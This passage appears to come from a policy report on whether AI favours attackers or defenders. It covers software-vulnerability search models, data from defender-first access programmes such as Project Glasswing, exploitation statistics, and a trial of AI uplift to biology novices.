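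*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a case in which defenders found a software flaw before attackers did. Google used AI to find the flaw in SQLite, a database engine, after human reviewers had missed it, and a patch removed it before the faulty version reached the public.

The precedent is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figures on how many flaws the improved fuzzers found or on whether break-ins became rarer, and the SQLite example involves one bug in one program. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for defenders, is a much larger trial of the same idea.

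Narayanan and Kapoor also use the precedent to argue against restrictions. They say that if developers train models to be useless at finding bugs, defenders lose a tool while determined adversaries train their own models. That is most plausible when the adversary is a government. A small criminal group has to wait for an open-weight model. Defenders without approved access also have to wait, and they include most of the ordinary defenders on whom the argument depends.

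### When both sides search harder

AI that makes everyone better at finding flaws could help either attackers or defenders more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied the more general question of how the balance changes when both sides of a conflict invest more. They used contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into a chance of winning, and built simple models of a ground invasion and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. In both models, growing investment favoured attackers when investment was low and defenders once it was high enough.

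Murphy and Stone explain the result for software with two facts: an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, and a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. When both sides have searched only a little, they have probably found different flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds still works. But a defender who searches long enough can find nearly all the flaws, and then the attacker's discoveries are mostly useless. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that the pattern may apply to uses of AI that mainly scale up what people can already do.

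A toy model makes the pattern easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and Garfinkel and Dafoe did not propose it in this form. A program contains M flaws. Attackers and defenders search it separately with equal effort x, where x is the average number of times a search would come across any given flaw. Each side then misses a given flaw with probability e^−x and finds it with probability 1 − e^−x. Defenders patch everything they find. Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it and the defenders have missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

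M(1 − e^−x) · e^−x

This comes to about 9% of M at x = 0.1, 25% at x = 0.7 and 5% at x = 3. Attackers do best at an effort of roughly 0.7, where each side finds half the flaws. The table gives the numbers for a program with 1,000 flaws, and its last column shows the results if defenders patch only half the flaws they find.

| Search effort x | Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders patch all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders patch half |
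|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 86 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 503 | 250 | 377 |
| 3 | 950 | 47 | 499 |
| 7 | 999 | 1 | 500 |

Even after the advantage shifts to defenders, attackers may have many flaws left to exploit. At an effort of x = 3 they still have 47, and they may need only one. The expected number drops below one at an effort of about 7, ten times the effort at which attackers do best.

Defenders could win by being richer and more numerous, because they can search harder for flaws. In this model, if they always search three times as hard as the attackers, the attackers never have more than about 105 usable flaws, compared with a peak of 250 when both sides search equally hard.

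Incomplete patching limits the defenders' advantage. If defenders patch only a share q of the flaws they find, the number of usable flaws is M(1 − e^−x)(1 − q(1 − e^−x)), which approaches M(1 − q) as both sides search harder. If they patch 90% of what they find, 100 of the 1,000 flaws stay open however good the search becomes. If they patch half or less, every improvement in shared search tools gives attackers more usable flaws. So the same AI could make a company safer if it reliably installs patches and less safe if it neglects them.

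Some of the model's assumptions don't hold for real software. Murphy and Stone note that some attacks need several flaws at once, which makes each patch more valuable. They also note that new features and some patches introduce new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching. They quote Lohn's expectation that AI will produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same AI system, they will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders who search and patch early, because attackers will keep finding flaws that those defenders have already fixed, but it doesn't help defenders who never search.

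Better tools for writing software would reduce M. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires, and memory-safe programming languages rule out a common class of errors from the start. These methods prevent flaws that would otherwise need patches, so they avoid the limit set by repair. They take effect only as organisations replace old software, though, and the utilities discussed earlier can keep theirs for decades.

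### Best shots and weakest links

Whether large numbers help defenders also depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extremes in 1983. In weakest-link protection, everyone's safety depends on the least careful defender. His example is an imaginary island where each landowner builds a dike along one stretch of coast, and the sea floods in over the lowest dike. In best-shot protection, one successful defender is enough to protect everybody, as when several batteries fire at a single incoming missile and the city is safe if any of them hits it. The economist Hal Varian applied these ideas to computer systems in 2004 and found that adding people makes a system less reliable when its safety depends on whoever makes the least effort.

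Adding defenders helps when only one of them needs to succeed, but hurts when all of them must. Searching for a flaw in shared software is close to the first case, known as a best-shot problem. If 100 people search and each has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Keeping intruders out of a network that 100 suppliers can log in to is a weakest-link problem, because a breach of any one supplier can let them in. If each supplier is 99% likely to withstand an attack, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or only 37%.

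Both calculations assume that the defenders succeed or fail independently. A hundred searchers who all run the same tool may do little better than one, with a 5% chance of success between them. If 100 organisations all depend on one product that withstands attack 99% of the time, the chance that they all hold is 99%, up from 37% if they failed independently. But in the other 1% of cases they all fail together. For catastrophic misuse, that may be much worse than a few separate failures, because a society can usually cope with one closed hospital but not with a hundred closed on the same day.

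For the same reason, the 37% can sound more alarming than it should. If the organisations fail independently, an average of one in the 100 is breached. That is a disaster only if the breach opens a way into the others, or if everyone depends on the organisation that fails. Resilience measures that separate networks and provide backups aim to prevent both.

Many defences fall between the two extremes. In Buterin's imagined pandemic, the outbreak ends with 60% of people following the advice, because each person who does so slows the virus a little. Vaccines are partly a best shot, because one laboratory can design a vaccine for everybody, but factories still have to make the doses and health workers have to give them. The premise that a fix costs almost nothing to copy therefore holds much better for software than for medicine.

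Defenders gain most when they can turn a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one. A company that updates its product automatically does the work once for every customer, including the careless ones. Attackers have long profited from methods that work on many victims at once. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* recommends to policymakers that defenders copy them with measures that each protect many organisations, because such measures do the most good for the least money. Manufacturers could do this against password guessing of the kind used in Monterrey by making buyers replace the default password before first use, so that no customer has to remember to do it.

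It is unclear how far the work of the best defenders spreads. Murphy and Stone say that some of what the largest technology companies spend on security also protects people who own Apple devices and companies that run services on Google's infrastructure. But companies that use Google's infrastructure often have enough software of their own that they need to pay for its security too. The technology entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026) is more pessimistic in *Anthropic Mythos*, where he says he thinks that protection at the top doesn't trickle down and that the many smaller organisations will stay unpatched for years. Murphy and Stone's distinction explains much of the disagreement, because protection reaches organisations through products that somebody else maintains, but doesn't extend to software that they wrote for themselves or have stopped updating.

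### What attackers can still choose

Attackers can pick their targets, so the weakest defence matters more to them than the average one. They can also hold back a working exploit until a holiday weekend or a crisis, so the defence has to work every day.

AI may make it more expensive to defend everything. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes that older automated security tools needed little computation, while the most powerful AI needs a lot. Suppose examining a program thoroughly with AI costs $1,000. A company with 500 programs would pay $500,000 to examine them all, while an attacker could pay $1,000 to examine only the one that looked weakest.

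Sharing the cost of examining software partly answers this objection. If 10,000 organisations use the same program, a single examination protects all of them for ten cents each. An organisation with custom software has to pay for the whole examination itself. Defenders' combined wealth is therefore most useful for protecting programs that many of them use, where a single flaw also does the most damage.

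Murphy and Stone point to a protection that the list of premises leaves out, the shortage of trained attackers. Until recently, there were far more vulnerable organisations than trained attackers could attack. An attack required skilled people at many steps, and many people with those skills could earn a good living legally. A badly defended company was therefore fairly safe as long as attacking it wasn't worth anyone's time. AI can replace much of that labour. Once an attacker can run a thousand copies of a model, the small number of attackers no longer protects defenders much.

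Defenders can also run copies, and they have more money to spend on them. Murphy and Stone cite a projection of $213 billion in cybersecurity spending for 2025, but some companies spend far more than others. They report a British government finding that only 40% of UK businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Much of the defenders' extra money belongs to organisations that are already well protected.

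If an attacker has to get through three independent layers on a single route into a system, and each layer stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But a large organisation has many routes. *Core Collapse*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that the attacker has to complete every step on one route, but any route will do. With 1,000 independent routes that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, an attacker who tries them all has a 63% chance of getting in, and AI makes it easier to try them all.

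Layers can also fail together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all three layers contain the same flaw, perhaps because they run on the same operating system. An attacker who exploits that flaw gets through all three, so the overall chance of success rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Removing the shared flaw would therefore help far more than improving any single layer. Narayanan and Kapoor use this danger to argue against nonproliferation. They argue that if only a few companies may offer powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and they compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their point is fair, but open models don't guarantee variety, since everybody can download the same popular one.

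Many defensive tools work equally well for attackers. A program that finds flaws in a company's own software will also find them in other people's. Even a patch can help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was, as in the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues. A fix may take almost no effort to copy, but once it is shared, attackers can study it and may exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

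Buterin accepts that many technologies are hard to classify and that their roles can change over time. He thinks unclear cases don't refute the principle, just as disputes about what counts as freedom don't make freedom meaningless. But AI bug-finding, the main precedent for the argument, is one of the unclear cases. Air filters, offline backups and two-factor authentication are much easier to classify as defensive, because an attacker can do little with them. Speeding up their development is safer than speeding up tools that help whichever side uses them first.

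### Attackers first, defenders later

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the country on technical questions. Their June 2026 report, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, judges that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term but could favour defenders in the longer term.

The near-term judgement depends on which tasks AI can shorten. AI can reduce the number of steps in finding a flaw, writing an exploit or composing a deceptive message, and speed up the rest. But defenders have to check whether an alarm is real, coordinate several teams, and install a patch without stopping a service that people rely on. An attacker who makes a mistake can often try again, while a hospital that installs a faulty patch may have to cancel operations. The National Academies add that AI security tools can introduce new vulnerabilities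 into the systems they are supposed to protect.

In the longer term, defenders may gain an advantage from being able to see inside their own systems. Many organisations now check their security only from time to time. The National Academies describe a future in which AI continuously searches for flaws, patches them, watches for intruders and responds to incidents, using one up-to-date picture of the whole network. This works better the more of its own systems an organisation can see, and attackers would find it hard to see as much.

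In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, attackers also gain first and defenders later. Defenders eventually win in their software model because the flaws run out, whereas in the National Academies' account they win if they reorganise how they work. The sequence is more plausible because two separate arguments lead to it, but neither is a measurement. According to the consultation, which produced no formal findings, there is no widely accepted way to measure how AI is changing the balance.

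The National Academies draw a comparison with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when people connected computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Security improved through better programming practices, a new security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. This is a mixed precedent for catastrophic misuse, because it took major incidents to bring about those improvements.

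How long the dangerous period lasts matters more than who wins in the end. Paul England, a co-author of the consultation, calls the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, and says the main task is to shorten the interval before defenders gain the advantage. In the ASU News interview *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), a co-author says this depends on coordination, partnerships between government and business, and incentives to invest in defence. According to the consultation, limits on access to advanced models should buy some time but are unlikely to last as capabilities spread.

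Blank doubts that a single round of investment will be enough. He argues that if AI-designed attacks keep growing exponentially, defenders have to increase their spending at the same rate, because there is no stable situation to return to. He too hopes that the next generation of AI defences will eventually create a stable situation. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result gives some support to that hope, but only for defenders who match attackers' growing investment, since those who don't will lose.

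Buterin says the objection he found most compelling, which was also about time, came from critics in AI safety. They told him that his programme would be fine if the world had fifty years to build better defences, but that superintelligent AI might be only about six years away. In that case, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous ones. Buterin accepts much of this. He would start with legal liability for the people who use, offer and develop AI, and he suggests extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, to give them a reason to secure it.

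If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support what he calls a soft pause. Governments would prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets the hardware keep running only with weekly approval from three international bodies. Buterin is more concerned here with losing control of superintelligent AI than with misuse by people, but his soft pause is still prevention meant to gain time, like the delays that Toner supports.

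## Has giving defenders the best AI first made software safer?

A delay in the spread of AI capabilities helps defenders only if they repair something in the meantime. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to speed up the repairs by giving selected defenders early access to their strongest models for finding software flaws. Defenders have since found flaws much faster. They have fixed many of the flaws in their own products, but apparently a much smaller share of those in software that volunteers maintain. It is still unclear whether attackers have achieved less as a result.

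### How defender-first access works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, saying it wanted to give defenders "a durable advantage". Anthropic and 11 other companies took part at launch, including Amazon Web Services and Apple, according to Forrester's *Project Glasswing Shows That AI Will Break The Vulnerability Management Playbook*. By May the project had about 50 partners, which use Claude Mythos Preview on widely used software that they build or maintain. Anthropic also promised more than $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security organisations, according to a news story reposted on longform.social.

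Anthropic runs a separate search of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the procedure. The model produces a list of suspected flaws. Security researchers, mostly from six outside firms, try to reproduce each one, judge how severe it is, and write a report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have until Anthropic publishes the details, which happens after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch is released, whichever comes first. Some maintainers prefer unchecked findings, which Anthropic sends them directly.

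While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes only a hash of its description in a public ledger. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and nobody can reconstruct the text from it. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description hasn't changed.

OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, grew out of a scheme based on the premise that advanced tools should reach defenders broadly but "access should scale with trust" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's tighter control. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued that attackers can already do real harm with mid-tier models.

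Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue is for general defence, and Red gives verified organisations more advanced models for authorised security research. OpenAI also offers access through security companies whose products defenders already use, as it explained in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). In September it committed $1 billion to essential services, mostly as subsidised access, training and technical support rather than cash, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

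OpenAI's October blueprint for governments, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants more money to fix decades-old problems such as weak access controls and neglected maintenance. The defender's window is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer, although OpenAI sells the tools it thinks defenders should use in that time.

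Security researchers say the limits on the Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

### A contest with planted flaws

The best controlled evidence comes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in August 2025, before either programme began. Seven teams built AI systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find. They then tested whether each patch removed the flaw without breaking the program.

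DARPA reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

The contest shows that AI can do the technical part of the work cheaply. But the 43 patches are the combined result of seven systems, since a flaw counted as patched if any one of them managed it. Unlike the contest, Project Glasswing also needed maintainers to read, agree to and release each patch, and customers to install it.

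### From suspicion to repair

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Researchers had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating. More than a third of the serious warnings they checked were therefore false or exaggerated.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Coopersmith pointed out that the dashboard uses "disclosed" to mean reported to maintainers, not made public. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports, more than half, without human review.

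Anthropic (2026) has kept updating these counts on a public dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 0.4% of the suspected flaws by May and 1.7% by November. These figures understate how well maintainers responded, because they include flaws that maintainers may not have known about. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, 6% had been patched by May and 12% by November.

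Much of the delay happens before a maintainer sees anything. Anthropic says that human review limits its pace and that it has yet to report many of the flaws that reviewers have confirmed. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the other 4,147 may be duplicates or may have reached maintainers by another route, but the rest are real flaws that are still unfixed.

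In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many of the 90-day periods had only just begun. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those fixes itself and probably misses some. Maintainers were already so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Even if all 629 patches known in November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The 90-day periods had ended by then, so they can't explain the missing patches. Some of the unpatched flaws were surely false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed fixes for others, but such a large remainder suggests a lasting shortage of people to assess and repair flaws.

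The security writer Bruce Schneier doubted the figures. After the May report, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." He objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

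Anthropic withholds details of flaws for a good reason, since attackers could use them before users have installed a patch. But this also prevents outsiders from checking the company's claims about its own product. The same lack of data makes it hard for Schneier to show that other models are just as good. Anthropic has since answered part of the objection by naming more of the individual flaws on its dashboard. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. Outsiders still can't check most of what the partners have found in their own software.

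### What the count of 217 measures

In November, the press cited a much lower number of fixes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, reports 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Its author, Patrick Garrity, calls this "a staggering failure".

VulnCheck's figure of 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. On the same date, Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, treats the 217 as a subset of the 629. So VulnCheck's figure is an accurate count of ledger entries but understates the number of repairs.

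The difference between the ledger and the dashboard matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic recorded just 15 additional fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's count rose by 208. In September, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by then, in bulk, so slow record-keeping may explain part of the gap.

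Garrity is right to complain about the mismatch, since the ledger is meant to let outsiders verify Anthropic's claims. They currently cannot use its "fixed" entries to verify about two-thirds of the repairs Anthropic counts.

VulnCheck also questions the share of findings that Anthropic describes as real, which had risen to 94.2%. The figure covers only the findings that outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also includes findings that may be useless to the project, such as flaws that somebody else had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code.

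Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, illustrates the problem. Anthropic sent its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 covered in his published results, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. The other nine were still awaiting assessment, according to VulnCheck.

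A smaller review by European agencies had better results than curl's. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the agencies used several frontier models to review 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. The results may differ from curl's because of the software, the models or the amount of checking beforehand.

The model also tends to overstate severity. Garrity compared the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When repair is the bottleneck, overstated ratings make it harder for maintainers to tell which flaws to fix first.

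### Repairs by the owners of the code

Organisations that own their software seem to have done much better. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Altogether the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of these they fixed.

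Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available. Anthropic says a large part of the reason is that these organisations have paid engineers who can change the code without asking anyone else, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This result supports giving defenders good AI and time to use it, but it doesn't show that they need a model nobody else has.

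A head start with a restricted model may be more useful for deciding which flaws to repair than for finding them, because open-weight models are further behind at developing exploits. Defenders who can test which flaws lead to working attacks can repair those first.

AI can also write the patches. OpenAI supports Patch the Planet, a project run with the security company Trail of Bits. Specialists reproduce each problem, remove duplicates and test a proposed fix before the software's maintainers decide whether to accept it. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October Patch the Planet had 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects. Its staff had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466.

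That is 23% of the findings, compared with 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the projects and counting rules differ, but including a tested patch with a bug report probably helps. Two-thirds of the findings still had no patch.

Trail of Bits then examined more than 130 of the accepted changes and found 21 regressions, where something that had worked before stopped working. Sixteen affected how the software functioned, four affected how it was built or tested, and one affected its speed. The company, which was assessing its own work, reported that none of them broke a security protection. A rate of about one regression for every six changes is high enough to give a hospital or a power company a reason to test patches before installing them.

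Newer tools include such testing. In November OpenAI introduced Defense Factory, whose agents trace a flaw through the code and prepare a fix for engineers to review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) explains that a companion product can then attack the patched program to see whether the original exploit still works. This tests only the program's security, so people still have to check that everything else works.

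### Are defenders running out of flaws to find?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, defenders eventually win because a program has a limited number of flaws and both sides end up finding the same ones. Events in 2026 provide evidence on both claims.

Different searchers seem to be finding the same flaws more often. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, have several times seen another researcher independently find a bug that AI tools had already identified. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, although a bulk correction of old entries could explain part of the jump.

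Anthropic now considers rediscovery of flaws likely enough to shorten its disclosure deadline. It will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before disclosing serious flaws reported from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). A long period of secrecy protects users less if another model will soon find the same flaw.

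The flaws are not running out, however. Firefox is a good test because Mozilla had searched it so thoroughly in the spring. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers and said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Some may be in code Mozilla had added since the spring, but the earlier model probably missed others that were already there.

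This suggests that the number of flaws that matter grows with the ability of the best searcher, whereas in the toy model it is constant. A defender who has fixed everything that one generation of models can find has to start again with the next. That favours defenders who get each new model first and finish their repairs before attackers catch up, but it is bad for those still fixing the flaws that earlier models found.

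Searching important software for vulnerabilities is affordable. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. TechCrunch put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per vulnerability. It is less clear how many have been patched. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners patched all of them. IBTimes Australia reports only that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and cautions that there has been little independent checking.

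### Has exploitation gone down?

To know whether software is safer, we need to look at what attackers achieve, which can change independently of how much defenders patch.

Hackaday (2026), citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by November. In 2025 it averaged around 100 a month. Some of the flaws fixed in 2026 had probably existed for years, so removing them is progress. But the high count also reflects how many flaws there were, and it doesn't measure how many customers have installed the fixes.

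The usual measure of what attackers do is a list of flaws they are known to have exploited, kept by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Newly discovered flaws get a number in a separate public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by November, about 200 were on CISA's list, or one in 475.

VulnCheck keeps a broader list of exploited flaws. It identified 495 with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026), about 15% more than the 432 it reported for the first half of 2025 (*State of Exploitation*). Over the same period, however, exploited flaws fell from 1.9% to 1.4% of all flaws catalogued.

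In an interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity estimated that the catalogue had grown by about 45% and exploitation by only 5 to 10%. He seems to be comparing with the second half of 2025, since VulnCheck's total of 884 for that year leaves 452 for those six months. Some commentary has gone further and claimed that exploitation isn't growing.

The falling percentage is weak evidence of greater safety, because it would also fall if researchers used AI to catalogue thousands of trivial flaws while attackers carried on as before. Garrity mentions that add-ons for WordPress, a system for running websites, may account for 5,000 to 10,000 of this year's entries. The absolute number is more informative, and it suggests that the surge in discoveries had not led to a surge in new exploitation by the end of June.

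Other data make even that conclusion less secure. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 exploited flaws, compared with VulnCheck's 495, and attributes 82 of them to CISA's list. If the 82 were counted the same way as the roughly 200 reported for November, CISA added more flaws in the four months after June than in the six months before. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, announced that "newly exploited" vulnerabilities had jumped from 8% to 40% in the second quarter, a different measure from VulnCheck's but one that moved in the opposite direction.

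These lists also contain only attacks that somebody has noticed and reported. If a government quietly breaks into a power company, the attack may not appear on them for years. Better monitoring adds attacks that would previously have gone unseen, and Garrity thinks this explains some of the recent growth.

The first-half figures are a particularly weak test of Project Glasswing, which had been running for only 12 weeks at the end of June. Attackers often take longer than that to start using a flaw. VulnCheck puts the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation at 80 days. Many of the flaws Anthropic had found were not yet public.

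Nobody knows what would have happened without the programme. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support the warnings about danger. But we'd expect a low number whether the flaws were harmless or the programme worked, because flaws that defenders find and repair before attackers learn of them also appear in the data as unexploited.

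In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). That share, 1.3%, is about the same as for all flaws. AI-assisted research evidently finds some flaws that attackers want, but the figure can't show how many attacks the early repairs prevented.

Prevention may also explain why exploitation did not surge. For most of the first half, attackers could not download a model comparable to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview itself. If this restricted access kept exploitation fairly steady, exploitation may rise when open-weight models catch up. Garrity suggests a third possibility, that there are only so many attackers and they keep returning to the products they know. This fits Murphy and Stone's point about the shortage of trained attackers.

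The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of the risk of catastrophic misuse, because one flaw in a product that thousands of hospitals use could do more damage than several hundred flaws in website add-ons. The total could stay steady whether or not that one flaw had been fixed.

Anthropic and OpenAI could produce better evidence without withholding help from anyone for long. They cannot search every open-source project at once, so they could randomize the order among projects of similar importance. Independent testers could then attack both the projects that had received help and those still waiting, using the tools ordinary attackers have. If the testers broke into the projects that had received help much less often, that would be the first direct evidence that early access makes software safer.

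## Can a society be protected against an engineered pandemic it failed to prevent?

Defenses against a pandemic are harder to distribute than a software patch, which a company can send to a million customers at almost no cost. Every mask, test and dose of vaccine has to reach a particular person who is willing to use it, while the pathogen copies itself and can spread from person to person without any further effort by the attacker.

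In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concludes that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited". He writes that biological agents "spread rapidly on their own", whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely quickly, much of the damage will occur before they can respond. He hopes better technology will eventually shift the balance towards defenders, but until then he expects preventive safeguards to be the main line of defence. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders could keep up if they invest enough.

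The asymmetry is strongest for defences that cannot start until somebody has identified the pathogen. Other defences work against anything that travels through the air, though they would do little against a disease that spread through food or water. A filter in a school's ventilation system removes particles whatever they carry, and it can already be running when an attack begins. People in Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042 rely on such defences, and Amodei also lists air purification and better protective equipment among the measures worth developing. The dispute is therefore partly about whether societies will install these defences in time.

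Defenders can also end an outbreak without stopping every infection. An outbreak grows when the reproduction number, R (the average number of people each infected person infects), is above 1, and it shrinks and eventually ends if R stays below 1. Several imperfect defences can together bring R below 1 even if none could do so alone.

### How much AI helps a novice

The need for these defences depends partly on how many people could start an engineered pandemic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of the time without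 the classifiers that normally block dangerous content.

Four of those 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. A gap this small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759), but so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group reached the step. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

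*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, suggests that the models gave bad advice. It examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with a choice that participants could work out on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 then used an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work, so this doesn't prove that correct advice would have helped the others succeed. But it weakens the claim that lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

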